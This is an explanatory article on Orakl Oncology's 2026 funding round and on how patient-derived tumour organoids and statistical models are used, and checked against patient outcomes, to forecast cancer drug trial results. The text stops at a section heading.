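# Orakl Oncology's $34 million funding round and the prediction of cancer drug trials with AI

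## The November 2026 funding round and what Orakl sells

Orakl Oncology is a Paris biotechnology company that forecasts for drugmakers how cancer drugs will do in clinical trials. Its scientists grow organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of patients' tumour cells, and test drugs on them. They then combine the results with the patients' medical records in a statistical model. On 12 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $34 million (€30 million) in a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital after seed funding. The Swedish investor Norrsken VC and the French investor Singular led the round.

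Chaturvedi (2026), in *Orakl Oncology Raises $34 Million in Series A Co-Led by Norrsken VC*, lists InfraVia, Serena, teampact.ventures, Plug and Play, and the Patient Autonome Fund, which the French public investment bank Bpifrance manages, among the new investors. Verve Ventures, Speedinvest and HCVC invested again. Pennic (2026), in *Orakl Oncology Raises $34M to Scale Virtual Cancer Patient Cohorts*, names a few individual investors, including Stan Polu, Jacques Boitreaud, Mostafa El Sayed and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Singular had already led Orakl's previous round, so only one of the two lead investors was new to the company.

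Orakl plans to produce five times more laboratory data, move from colorectal and pancreatic cancer into lung and gastric cancer, and open teams in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Orakl Oncology raises $34M to predict cancer drug results with AI*. Chaturvedi adds that the company wants to apply its forecasts to more than ten drug development programmes and do more work on finding new drug targets. Most of this depends on obtaining more tumours, because the model learns from tissue and records from the same person, and each new type of cancer requires more of both. Pennic reports that Orakl is negotiating with more than 15 further cancer centres in Europe, North America and Asia.

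### From a hospital laboratory to a company

Orakl came out of Gustave Roussy, a cancer hospital and research institute in Villejuif, on the southern edge of Paris. Fanny Jaulin led a research team there and ran a programme called ORGANOMIC. She founded the company with two engineers, Gustave Ronteix, who works on quantitative biology and immuno-oncology, and Diane-Laure Pagès, who works on cancer biology. When Gustave Roussy (2023) announced the spin-out in March 2023, the institute's technology-transfer arm was also a co-founder. The company already owned a collection of what it called tumour avatars, each a culture of a patient's tumour cells together with that patient's clinical data. Jaulin is now chief executive, Pagès chief operating officer and Ronteix chief technology officer.

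Orakl's link to a hospital matters more to it than such a link would to most software firms. To learn how a drug's effect in the laboratory relates to its effect in a person, a modeller needs living tissue from that person and a record of what happened to them afterwards, and few places have both. Jaulin made roughly this point in an interview with Verve Ventures, one of Orakl's investors. She said other companies work on either biology or data, and she thinks neither makes sense alone. She was less attached to organoids, which she called the best recipe available at present, and said Orakl would switch if something better came along in five or ten years.

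She also explained why Orakl chose colorectal and pancreatic cancer. The big advances of recent decades were targeted drugs, which act on a particular molecular fault in the tumour, and immunotherapies, which direct the patient's immune system against it. In Jaulin's account, neither has done much for these two cancers, so doctors still rely on old chemotherapies and drugmakers see an unmet need. That is a good commercial reason to start there, but it also means that much of the patient data available for building Orakl's model concerns chemotherapy. Targeted drugs and immunotherapies are now routine in lung cancer, so the company's expansion there will involve kinds of treatment it had less chance to learn about from its first two cancers.

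Orakl raised its first €3 million in October 2023 in a round led by Speedinvest and joined by HCVC and Verve Ventures, according to the company's press release, *Orakl Oncology raises €3 million to develop its techbio platform* (Sciad, 2023). Singular led an €11 million seed round in December 2024, with support from Bpifrance. The company's announcement of that round, *Orakl Oncology Raises €11 million to Launch First-in-class AI-powered Drug Development Products* (1stOncology, 2024), put the total so far at nearly €15 million, including an award from a scientific foundation. Adding the €30 million of 2026 gives a little under €45 million, or about $50 million at the new round's exchange rate. This matches the total that Stanciuc and Pennic report, which therefore seems to include some prize money as well as investment.

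### O-Predict and O-Validate

The company sells two products, which it announced with the 2024 round. O-Predict forecasts how patients will respond to a drug candidate. Suppose a drugmaker has a new compound for pancreatic cancer and has to decide whether to pay for a large trial. Orakl tests the compound on organoids from many different pancreatic tumours. It assembles a virtual cohort, a set of modelled patients chosen to resemble those the trial would enrol, and the model estimates how many would respond and how long they would go before their cancer worsened. The drugmaker can ask for the same estimates for the current treatment or a competitor's drug and compare them.

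Orakl also offers to use O-Predict to design drug combinations and look for predictive biomarkers. A predictive biomarker is a measurable feature of the patient or tumour, such as a mutation, that indicates which patients a drug is likely to help.

O-Validate tests a hypothesis that the client brings. For example, a biotech company might suspect from searching genetic databases that tumours with a certain mutation cannot live without a certain protein. Orakl's scientists can block the protein in organoids with and without the mutation and see which ones die. Orakl describes the result as "biological evidence of causality". This is fair for tumour cells in a dish, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same thing would happen inside a patient.

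O-Predict is a much bolder product than O-Validate. A client can have another laboratory repeat an O-Validate experiment within weeks, but can check an O-Predict forecast only against the trial itself, which may take years and which the client may cancel because of the forecast. Norrsken says the system forecasts trials with 90% accuracy.

Orakl has not been selling its products for long. It wrote in December 2024 that it was already marketing both, but Pennic puts the commercial launch just over a year before the 2026 round, which would be autumn 2025. Orakl also said in 2024 that it planned to use its platform to choose drugs to license from others, and to build its own drug pipeline. If it does, it will have a financial interest in some of the drugs it assesses.

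### Phases, arms and endpoints

A new cancer drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose. Doctors might give the drug to 30 patients, a few at a time, and raise the dose until the side effects become too severe. In phase II, they look for signs that the drug works, for instance by treating 80 people with advanced pancreatic cancer and counting how many tumours shrink. In phase III, they randomly assign several hundred patients to either the new drug or the standard of care, the treatment they would normally get, and compare the results.

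Each group in such a trial is called an arm. A phase III trial that gives 250 people the new drug and 250 people standard chemotherapy has two arms, and many phase II trials have only one. Doctors then measure how the patients in each arm fare. Most of the forecasts that Orakl sells concern one of these measures:

- Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, commonly at least 30% in diameter on a scan. If 20 patients out of 80 reach that mark, the response rate is 25%.
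- Progression-free survival (PFS) is the time from the start of treatment, or from entry into the trial, until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Someone who starts treatment in January and whose scan shows new growth in July has a PFS of six months. For a whole arm, researchers usually give the median, the point by which half of the patients have got worse or died.
- The hazard ratio is the rate of an event such as progression in one arm divided by the rate in the other. If 10% of the patients who are still free of progression get worse each month on chemotherapy, and 7% on the new drug, the hazard ratio is about 0.7.

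Trials also record overall survival, the time until death from any cause. Patients care about this measure most, but it takes longer to collect, and the treatments people receive after the trial make the tested drug's effect on survival harder to measure.

Of the three measures, only the hazard ratio directly shows whether the new drug beats the old one, because it compares two arms of a trial, while response rate and median PFS each describe one. The hazard ratio can be calculated from the two arms' median PFS if the rate of progression in each arm stays constant over time. Median PFS then equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate, so the hazard ratio is the old drug's median PFS divided by the new drug's. For example, a drug that lifts median PFS from six months to eight has a hazard ratio of 6/8, or 0.75. Real patients do not progress at a constant rate, so the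 conversion is only a rough guide.

None of these measures can replace the others. A drug can shrink many tumours quickly, which gives a high response rate, but have a poor PFS because the tumours start growing again a month later. Another drug can keep tumours the same size for a year and have a response rate near zero.

### How often cancer drugs fail

Orakl has based its case on the same figure since its first funding round, a 96% failure rate in clinical trials. The company cited it in its 2023 release, and European Biotechnology's *Orakl Oncology SA raises €3m to advance tumour modelling* and Verve Ventures repeated it. In its 2024 release, the company restated the figure as a success rate, writing that only 4% of drug candidates will reach cancer patients.

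The 2023 release cites a page from the data service Statista in a footnote for the 96% failure rate. The text of Statista's *Clinical trial success rates by therapeutic area 2020* puts a cancer drug's chance of getting from phase I to approval at 2.4%. That is a failure rate of 97.6%, slightly higher than Orakl's figure. Statista took its number from a March 2020 study, which relied on models of success rates from 2014, 2016 and 2019, so the underlying numbers were several years old when Orakl first used them.

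Estimates from sources unconnected to Orakl are similar. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, from the drug-pipeline data firm Citeline, puts the likelihood of approval for a cancer drug in phase I at 4.7%. The figure for all diseases was 6.7% as of 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, and individual fields ranged from 4.5% for respiratory disease to 19.1% for haematology, which places cancer near the bottom. An older study, *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, followed 24,448 cancer drug programmes between 2005 and 2018 and found that 3.3% went from phase I to approval. Its data also came from Citeline, so it is only a partial check on the newer estimate.

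These figures correspond to failure rates of 95.3% to 97.6%, a range that includes Orakl's 96%. The highest success rate, 4.7%, is about twice the lowest, 2.4%, but the company's argument does not depend on which figure is right.

More seriously, Orakl called the 96% a failure rate "in clinical trials", but all of these figures cover the whole path from a drug's first trial to approval, which requires getting through several trials. Single trials succeed much more often. Citeline found that 36% of the industry's trials that finished in 2025 succeeded, across all diseases, up from 33% the year before. O-Predict forecasts individual trials, whose success rate is closer to Citeline's 36% than to the 4% implied by Orakl's publicity.

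A percentage of correct forecasts is hard to interpret without knowing what was being predicted and how often the same guess every time would have been correct. Someone who knew no biology and predicted failure for every cancer drug entering phase I would be right about 95% of the time. Predicting failure for each individual trial would be right about 64% of the time, if cancer trials resemble the average.

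According to Statista, a cancer drug that reaches phase III has a 35.5% chance of approval. Combined with the 2.4% chance for drugs entering phase I, this implies that of 1,000 drugs that enter phase I, about 68 reach phase III and 24 reach the market. The estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different models, but it suggests that more than nine in ten drugs drop out before phase III, the most expensive trial. A forecast made before phase I or phase II could therefore identify the most failures, but it would have to rely on the least patient data.

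### Why they fail

Orakl's explanation has shifted a little. In 2023 the company said that drug candidates meet patients too late in development. In 2024 it blamed poor decisions based on mismatched data, and models that do not translate well to humans. Verve Ventures, in the introduction to its interview with Jaulin, said the industry still centres on mice and cannot predict how patients will respond, because cancer is complex and people differ. These accounts all come from Orakl or its shareholders, and they describe the problem that Orakl sells a solution to. They are still plausible, and the point about differences between patients is stronger than it may sound.

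A drug might halve the rate of progression in one patient out of five and do nothing for the rest. In a trial that enrols everybody, the hazard ratio would start out at about 0.9, because four fifths of the patients contribute a ratio of 1 and one fifth contribute 0.5. Researchers would need to observe roughly 2,800 progressions or deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, by the standard formula for a trial with two equal arms. Few cancer trials are nearly that large, so the drug would probably fail. If the researchers could identify the right fifth of patients beforehand and enrol only them, the hazard ratio would be 0.5 and they would need only about 65 events. This is the best argument for the biomarker side of O-Predict, and it holds whether or not the company can forecast the average result of a trial.

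Differences between patients are only part of the reason drugs fail in trials. Citeline attributes the wide variation in success rates between diseases to factors including how well researchers understand the biology, whether validated endpoints and trial designs exist, how strong the competition is, and what path regulators have set. A drugmaker can use organoids to study the biology, but can learn little from them about a rival drug that reaches the market first and raises the standard of care halfway through a trial. Drugs also fail because they harm people, and a culture of tumour cells cannot be used to detect damage to the heart or liver.

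## Growing a tumour sample in the lab and testing drugs on it

Fanny Jaulin's research team at Gustave Roussy published its method for growing organoids and testing drugs on them in 2023, the year Orakl left the institute. *Implementing patient derived organoids in functional precision medicine* (Cartry, Bedja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team grew organoids from 25 people with colorectal cancer and tested 25 approved drugs on them. Orakl may have changed some details since, but most laboratories follow the same sequence of steps.

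### From biopsy to organoid

A surgeon removes a piece of the tumour, or a radiologist draws out a thin core of tissue with a needle. Cartry and colleagues began processing every sample within an hour because cells die if processing is delayed. Needle cores contain less tissue than surgical samples, but researchers need them to study people with advanced cancer, many of whom never have an operation. Pathologists found no tumour cells in some cores and about 70% tumour cells in the best.

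Technicians then mince the tissue and soak it for an hour in enzymes that dissolve the material between the cells. The team compared three enzyme mixtures and kept the one that released the most living cells, about 10,000 per milligram of tumour. After filtering out the larger clumps, technicians mix the cells into a gel, set drops of it in a dish and cover them with a nutrient liquid. The usual gel, Matrigel, comes from a mouse tumour and resembles the protein layer that many tissues rest on. The liquid contains growth factors, proteins that make cells divide. In gut organoids, these proteins replace the signals that stem cells normally receive from the surrounding tissue, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harnessing human tumor organoids for cancer modeling and precision therapy*.

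Over the following weeks the cells multiply and form small balls. Every 7 to 14 days, technicians break the balls apart and spread the cells through fresh gel, a step called a passage. Testing 25 drugs took 300,000 to 400,000 cells per patient, so growing enough of them takes up most of the wait.

Before testing drugs, the laboratory has to check that it has grown the patient's cancer, since healthy cells from the sample can take over a culture. Cartry and colleagues compared the organoids with the original tumours under the microscope and looked for mutations in 18 cancer genes. Of the 35 mutations they could compare, 33 matched (94%). One organoid lacked a mutation that its tumour had, and another had a mutation that had not been detected in its tumour. Organoids also seem to stay similar to the original tumour for a long time. In July 2026, Drug Target Review reported that researchers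 at Weill Cornell Medicine had grown 220 organoids from 190 patients with 15 types of cancer, and that these retained the appearance, mutations and gene activity of the original tumours.

An organoid with the same mutations as the tumour may not respond to drugs in the same way. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application and challenges of tumor organoid technology in precision immunotherapy* that existing quality standards mostly cover shape and genes, and that the field has no agreed way to check whether an organoid behaves like the tumour. The best check is the patient's own response, which the next section covers.

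### How often it works and how long it takes

In most recent studies, about six in ten tumours grow, though laboratories define successful growth differently. Three German studies of pancreatic cancer show the difference. In *Pancreatic cancer patient-derived organoids capture therapy response and tumor evolution*, Gout and colleagues (2025) built a collection in Ulm and counted completed drug tests. In *Identifying Factors of Organoid Establishment in Pancreatic Cancer*, Wansch, Schneider and colleagues (2025) in Berlin counted cultures that reached a third passage. In *Patient‐derived tumor organoids highlight the potential of precision medicine*, Nitschke, Phan and colleagues (2025) in Hamburg followed cultures to a fourth passage.

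| Study | Cancer | What counted as success | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartry and colleagues | Colorectal, needle biopsies only | Organoids established | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 6 weeks to drug results (median) |
| Gout and colleagues | Pancreatic | Drug test completed | 61.5% | 32 days to drug results |
| Wansch and colleagues | Pancreatic | Third passage | 58% (36 of 62) | 28 days to third passage (median) |
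| Nitschke and colleagues | Pancreatic | Fourth passage | 34% (23 of 67) | 25 days to third passage (median) |

The Hamburg figure is low because of when success was counted, so it doesn't mean that the laboratory did badly. Organoids formed from 49 of the 67 tumours (73%), but only 33 cultures reached the third passage and 23 the fourth. Counting success at the first organoids would have more than doubled the reported rate. The Ulm figure depends on which patients are counted. The team recruited 169 patients and tested 83 organoids, which is 49% of everyone recruited, so the 61.5% must leave out some patients, perhaps because they had no usable sample.

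*Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies, in which success rates ranged from 31% to 100%. Experience seems to help, as *Patient-derived organoids in functional precision oncology* (2026) reports success rates of 50% to 80% for surgical samples of pancreatic cancer, and more than 80% in centres that process many of them.

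Technical failures lengthen the wait. In *Predicting therapeutic responses in metastatic colorectal cancer through personalized functional profiling* (2026), the median wait for results was 55.5 days, or 39 days excluding two cases in which the laboratory had to repeat the test. Some newer methods are much faster because they need far fewer cells. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* (2026) describes a technique that grows tiny organoids in droplets and gives results within 14 days of a colorectal biopsy. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, *Automated and personalized glioblastoma tumor organoid drug screening platform* (2026) reports a complete test in eight days. The laboratory separates the tumour into single cells and lets them clump together again, which avoids spending weeks growing more cells.

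People with metastatic pancreatic cancer usually start treatment within days of diagnosis, as Wansch and colleagues note, so even 28 days is too late for their first treatment. Orakl has less need for speed than a doctor with a patient waiting. Cartry and colleagues froze and regrew all 25 of their organoids, so a company can build up a frozen collection over years and thaw it when a client brings a drug. Tumours that never grow are a bigger problem for forecasting trials than the wait.

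### Dosing the organoids and reading the result

To test drugs, Cartry and colleagues broke the organoids into single cells, and a robot placed about 750 of them in a drop of gel in each well of a plastic plate. The cells had two days to form organoids again. Technicians then added each drug at three doses, with three wells per dose, and read the result on the eighth day after plating.

Most laboratories read it by measuring ATP, the molecule that living cells use to carry energy. A reagent bursts the cells and produces light in proportion to the ATP they release, so more light means more surviving cells. *Individualized drug screening in cholangiocarcinoma using organoid models and patient-derived tumor xenograft* (2025) gives the usual calculation:

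Survival (%) = 100 × (light from treated well − background) / (light from untreated well − background)

The background is the light from a well with gel and liquid but no cells. In an invented example, if a treated well gives 27,000 units of light, an untreated well gives 52,000 and the background is 2,000, survival is 100 × (27,000 − 2,000) / (52,000 − 2,000), or 50%.

"Survival" is a slightly misleading word for this, because treated organoids are compared with untreated ones that kept growing. Suppose a drug stops cells from dividing but kills none. If the untreated organoids grow fourfold during the test, survival is 25%. If they grow by only a fifth, it is 83%. The drug had the same effect in both cases, but the fast-growing tumour looks far more sensitive. Li and colleagues describe measures based on growth rate that correct for this, though fewer laboratories use them.

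### The dose-response curve

Plotting survival against dose usually gives an S-shaped curve, which statisticians fit with a formula:

V(c) = B + (100 − B) / (1 + (c/m)^h)

Here V is the percentage surviving at dose c, and B is the percentage that survives however high the dose. The midpoint m is the dose at which the curve has fallen halfway from 100 to B, and h sets how steeply it falls.

Researchers then reduce the curve to a single number, most commonly the IC50, which is the dose that halves survival. The alternative is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the average survival over the range of doses, where 1 means the drug did nothing and 0 means it killed everything at every dose. Analysts normally space the doses logarithmically, so the step from 0.1 to 1 counts as much as the step from 1 to 10.

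Two organoids can have the same IC50 but different AUCs. In another invented example, a drug is tested on organoids A and B at doses of 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar (µM, a unit of concentration). Survival is 91%, 50% and 9% in A, and 95%, 50% and 45% in B. Both have an IC50 of 1 µM. For A, average survival is 70.5% between the first two doses and 29.5% between the last two, so the AUC is 0.50. For B, the averages are 72.5% and 47.5%, so the AUC is 0.60. B's AUC is higher mainly because almost half its cells survive the highest dose, which the IC50 doesn't reflect.

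Some software reports the midpoint m as the IC50, which can be misleading. Organoid B fits the formula with B = 45, h = 2 and m = 0.32 µM, so such software would make it look about three times as sensitive as organoid A, although it is the more resistant of the two.

To decide what counted as a response, Cartry and colleagues scored each drug on each organoid by adding two numbers: the average organoid's AUC divided by this organoid's AUC, and the share of the graph above this organoid's curve. If the average organoid had an AUC of 0.60, organoid A, with an AUC of 0.50, would score 0.60/0.50 + 0.50, or 1.7. The team called a drug a "hit" if it scored above 1.9, as a quarter of all the scores did. They found 6.16 hits per organoid on average. That is about a quarter of the 25 drugs tested, so the average follows from the threshold they chose and is little evidence of how many drugs would work.

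According to Li and colleagues, the field has no standard cut-off, and most laboratories derive theirs from their own samples in a similar way. The review recommends reporting the IC50 or AUC itself where possible and, if a cut-off is necessary, relating it to the drug's level in patients' blood.

### Why the dose has to match the patient's blood

Almost any chemical will kill cells in a dish at a high enough dose. Organoid A has an IC50 of 1 µM, but if the drug only reaches 0.3 µM in patients' blood before side effects become intolerable, cell survival at that concentration would be 77%, based on the curve. The drug would probably do poorly in a trial even though it looks active in the lab.

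Real tumours can differ greatly on this scale. *Clone-By-Clone Therapy Guidance in Luminal Breast Cancer* (2026) gives a working range of 80 to 280 nanomolar for the chemotherapy paclitaxel in patients. Two of the three tumours tested had IC50s of about 10 and 13 nanomolar, well below that range. The third had an IC50 of 37,728 nanomolar, more than a hundred times the top of the range. Any reasonable cut-off would classify these three tumours the same way, but many cases are closer.

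The AUC also depends on the range of doses tested. Cartry and colleagues chose doses at or below the levels doctors measure in patients, and checked that they covered the average IC50. Other laboratories use one wide range for every drug, commonly 0.0001 to 100 µM, which makes drugs easier to compare. For paclitaxel, about two fifths of that range on a logarithmic scale is above any concentration a patient's blood would contain, so a good part of the AUC reflects doses that no patient could receive.

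Even so, blood levels are an imperfect guide. A patient's level peaks after an infusion and then falls, while organoids often sit in a constant dose for days. The level in the tumour may also differ from the level in the blood, particularly in the brain, and the glioblastoma study lists its reliance on blood levels as a limitation. For drugs that have not yet entered phase I, a company like Orakl has no measured level in patients and must estimate the organoid dose from animal studies and modelling. If that estimate is ten times too high, the forecast may be badly wrong even if the organoids are perfect copies of the tumours.

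### Filming the organoids instead

The ATP test destroys the organoids, so each well can be measured only once and gives a single number. That number cannot show whether a few organoids survived unharmed while the rest died, or whether the survivors would have started growing again a week later. In a patient, such regrowth would mean a short PFS.

Fillioux, Gontran and colleagues, including Jaulin, filmed colorectal organoids for *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Patient-Derived Organoid Videos Using Deep Learning* (2023). They grew the organoids in plates with cavities half a millimetre wide, one organoid to a cavity, and photographed them every 30 minutes for 100 hours, producing films of 8,241 organoids in 116 wells. One general-purpose image model outlined the organoid in each picture and another converted the outlined area into 768 numbers. A small neural network then learned to predict the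 ATP reading at the end of the experiment.

The network predicted ATP better than methods that ignore change over time, so the films contain extra information. Its average error was between 7% and 23% over most of the range. In the wells with the least ATP, which should include those where a drug worked best, the error was 34%, partly because any given error is a larger share of a small number. The group also split the data by well rather than by patient, so the network may have been trained on the same tumours it was tested on.

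A network trained to reproduce the ATP reading also learns the reading's faults. The group suggests training such a model on patients' outcomes instead. This seems the better use of the method, but it would require films of organoids from many patients whose outcomes are known.

### Whether two laboratories get the same answer

In November 2026, Zhu, Marlor and colleagues published four organoid drug screens in *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction*. The project, led from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, aimed to provide data for AI models that predict drug response. The first three screens used many of the same organoids and drugs, so the team could compare their results directly.

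| Screen | Organoids | Drugs | Exposure | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 colorectal | 100 | 5 days | Microscope images of stained cells |
| 2 | 5 colorectal | 40 | 5 days | ATP |
| 3 | 9 colorectal, 1 sarcoma | 100 | Two doses a day apart, read 24 hours after the second | ATP |
| 4 | 27 colorectal, 20 head and neck | 37 | 3 days | Microscope images of stained cells |

The team compared AUCs for every matching pair of drug and tumour model, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.645 between screens 1 and 3 (594 pairs), 0.547 between screens 1 and 2 (240 pairs), and 0.371 between screens 2 and 3 (280 pairs). Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation between screens, which is 42%, 30% and 14%.

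The two ATP screens agreed worst, even though they used the same readout, and the best agreement was between images and ATP. The readout was therefore probably not the main problem. When the team reviewed the procedures, they found that someone had not mixed the cells well enough in screen 2, so some wells started with more cells than others. AI models often predicted that screen's results less accurately than guessing the average result would have. The 0.645 therefore comes from the only comparison between two screens without a known fault.

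Even that figure may overstate how consistent organoid results are between laboratories. About a third of the matched pairs came from two ordinary cancer cell lines, which laboratories have grown for decades and can handle more consistently. The correlation also pools all the drugs. Two laboratories can easily agree on which drugs kill nearly everything and which kill almost nothing, yet disagree about which patient's organoid is most sensitive to a particular drug. A trial forecast needs agreement on both. The organoids in the three screens also came ready-made from a supplier, so the comparison leaves out differences that arise when laboratories grow their own from fresh tissue. Zhou and colleagues point out that Matrigel, for example, varies from batch to batch.

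A company can avoid much of this by testing everything in one laboratory with a fixed protocol. Cartry and colleagues retested all 25 drugs in their panel on one organoid two weeks later and got closely matching results. That is enough to compare one drug with another in the same collection, but it helps less when a client wants an outside laboratory to confirm a result, or when a company opens a second laboratory on another continent.

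### The tumours that do not grow

If four in ten tumours fail to grow, the forecast is based on the other six, which may not be typical. Wansch and colleagues established organoids from 67% of samples from metastases and 43% of those from the original tumour in the pancreas. If a laboratory collected equal numbers of both, about 61% of its organoids would come from metastases. None of the samples from lymph nodes grew. The culture liquid also seems to favour the "classical" subtype of pancreatic cancer, which tends to have a better outlook, over the more aggressive "basal-like" subtype, although the Berlin evidence for this comes from only 20 tumours.

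Patients whose tumours grow well in the lab may also be sicker. In Hamburg, people whose organoids kept growing lived for a median of 14 months, against 36 months for the rest, so a survival forecast based only on the first group would be far too pessimistic. Growth was no longer an independent predictor of survival after Nitschke and colleagues accounted for factors such as the stage of the cancer. Wansch and colleagues found hardly any difference in overall survival, 19.9 months against 19.2, but they cite a study led by Alice Boilève, of Gustave Roussy, that did find a link.

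Some of this bias does little harm. Most trials of new drugs for pancreatic cancer enrol people whose cancer has already spread, so a collection with many metastases may represent trial patients better than a balanced one would. The shortage of basal-like tumours is more worrying, because trials also enrol patients with these tumours, and they may respond differently.

Laboratories can try to grow more of the missing tumours. Wansch and colleagues suggest adjusting the culture liquid and watching the tissue as the enzymes work, to avoid damaging the cells. The faster methods might also help, because cultures that don't need weeks of expansion have less time to die out, but this is a guess until someone compares which tumours the methods lose. A statistical alternative is to give more weight to organoids from under-represented groups. This works only if the group has at least a few organoids,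 and it cannot make up for a kind of tumour that never grows in the lab.

### Missing immune cells, blood vessels and supporting tissue

According to Li and colleagues, most organoids in published studies contain only cancer cells, which makes them almost useless for testing some drugs. A checkpoint inhibitor, the most common type of immunotherapy, works by removing a brake on the patient's T cells, which then attack the tumour. Without T cells in the dish, a test would show no effect however well the drug worked in people. These organoids are also unsuitable for testing drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels. Nine of the 25 colorectal patients in the Gustave Roussy study had already received one of those drugs, so this limitation affects Orakl's original market as well as its planned move into lung cancer.

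Chemotherapy acts directly on cancer cells, so plain organoids are much better suited to testing it, but their surroundings still affect how they respond. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which pancreatic organoids became resistant to several chemotherapies when grown in a gel as stiff as a real tumour. Tests in ordinary soft gel might therefore make chemotherapy look more effective than it is.

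Researchers usually put the missing parts back, which biologists call co-culture. Some have grown melanoma organoids with immune cells from the same patient's lymph nodes or blood, and colorectal organoids with fibroblasts, the cells that build supporting tissue. Others have built small chips in which organoids have working blood vessels. The Weill Cornell researchers kept T cells and other immune cells in lung tumour organoids and used these organoids to test checkpoint inhibitors. They say the method can handle large numbers of tests.

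There is less evidence that such a test predicts what happens to patients. The best example in the review by Li and colleagues is a 2026 study by Song and others, who kept liver tumours alive on a chip with their own immune cells and exposed them to a checkpoint inhibitor and a drug that targets blood vessels. The test correctly identified all 7 patients who benefited and 12 of the 17 who did not. That is promising for a treatment that plain organoids could not have assessed, but because only 7 patients benefited, the true share of such patients that the test would identify could be as low as 59%.

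Co-cultures also make some of the earlier problems worse. Zhao and colleagues report that immune cells are hard to keep alive and active in the gel for long, and that rough or slow handling of the sample can destroy them before the culture begins. Each added cell type is another possible source of variation between laboratories. Co-cultures are also harder to freeze and thaw years later than cancer cells alone, so a company forecasting immunotherapy trials may have to go back to fresh tissue, with its delays and failures, much more often than one testing chemotherapy.

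## Checking the lab result against the patient's own response

To find out whether an organoid behaves like the tumour it came from, researchers treat it with the same drug the patient receives and classify it as sensitive or resistant. Doctors treat the patient as usual and measure the tumour on scans. If the test works, patients with sensitive organoids should do better than those with resistant ones.

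Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Derived Organoids Predict Treatment Response in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, ran one of the more careful comparisons. They took biopsies at several Dutch hospitals before patients started a new treatment. Their first analysis covers 42 organoids, of which 23 came from patients who received 5-fluorouracil (5-FU) and oxaliplatin, a standard pair of chemotherapy drugs. The team had set the cut-off between sensitive and resistant in an earlier study, and the people who assessed the scans did not know the laboratory results. For those 23 patients, the comparison came out like this:

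| | Tumours shrank | Tumours grew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organoid sensitive | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Organoid resistant | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 23 |

Four common measures of accuracy come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of responding patients whom the test identifies. Here it is 14 out of 15, or 93%. (The word is unfortunate, because a "sensitive" organoid is one that the drug harms.)
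- Specificity is the share of non-responding patients whom the test identifies, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of "sensitive" results that turn out right, 14 out of 18, or 78%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of "resistant" results that turn out right, 4 out of 5, or 80%.

All four change if the team moves the cut-off. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off because it uses the raw readings. There are 15 × 8 = 120 ways to pair a patient whose tumours shrank with one whose tumours grew, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the first patient's organoid was more sensitive. Smabers and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.88, or about 106 of the 120 pairs, compared with the 60 expected from guessing.

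The C-index applies the same idea to survival times. It is the share of patient pairs that the model put in the right order, counting only pairs in which researchers know who got worse first.

The test was right for 18 of the 23 patients (78%), but predicting that every patient's tumor would shrink would have been right for 15 (65%). The 80% figure for "resistant" results is also uncertain because it comes from only five patients. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 38% to 96%.

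### Orakl's results from 2024

In their 2023 Gustave Roussy study, Cartry and colleagues called each patient's set of drug results a "chemogram", but they could compare only a few patients with their organoids. Orakl and the institute presented a much larger comparison at a cancer conference in September 2024. *Multivariate analysis of functional organoid assays predicts patient responses in the clinic* (Gryspeert, Cartry and colleagues, 2024) covered 155 organoids, 85 from colorectal cancers and 70 from pancreatic cancers. The researchers tested each organoid with the drugs that its patient received after the culture was established. Orakl paid for the work, and several of the researchers are its employees or shareholders.

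The team could compare the lab result with the patient's own response in 56 patients. Sensitivity was 83%, specificity 88% and AUROC 0.903. For progression-free survival, they had data on 53 patients, and the C-index was only 0.59. It rose to 0.69 when they added clinical and molecular information to the model.

The team included only 56 patients, about a third of the collection, because it needed complete records of what happened to each person. The excluded patients may differ from those included. For example, someone who dies before the first scan has no measured response.

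Gryspeert and colleagues also don't give the number of patients who responded, which makes the 83% sensitivity hard to judge. Both 5 out of 6 responders and 25 out of 30 would fit the published percentages. With 6 responders, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and with 30, from 66% to 93%.

Perhaps the most persuasive result uses the growth modulation index, which divides the time a patient goes without progression on one treatment by the same measure for the previous treatment. Cancers usually become harder to treat, so the index tends to be below 1. In 73 cases, it was 1.81 when the drug had been a hit in the organoid test and 0.78 when it had not. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so a slow-growing cancer or good general health cannot easily explain the difference.

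The improvement in the C-index from 0.59 to 0.69 is harder to interpret. Doctors can already predict survival to some extent from a patient's records, and the abstract has no C-index for the clinical and molecular information alone. The organoids would have added almost nothing if that missing figure were 0.68, but a lot if it were 0.60.

There is some evidence that the organoid prediction adds to the other information. Its hazard ratio was 2.82, and it rose to 4.36 after the team accounted for that information. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is very wide, from 1.66 to 11.41, and a model with several variables tends to fit the 53 patients used to build it better than it would fit new ones. The abstract mentions no test on a separate group of patients.

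Gryspeert and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.89 for cancer type, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.58. An estimate cannot lie outside its confidence interval, so at least one of these numbers is wrong and the result is unusable as published. The 1.58 may be a misprint, because the lower limit and the reported p-value of 0.099 both fit a ratio of 1.89 and imply an upper limit of about 4.

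### Why response looks strong and PFS weak

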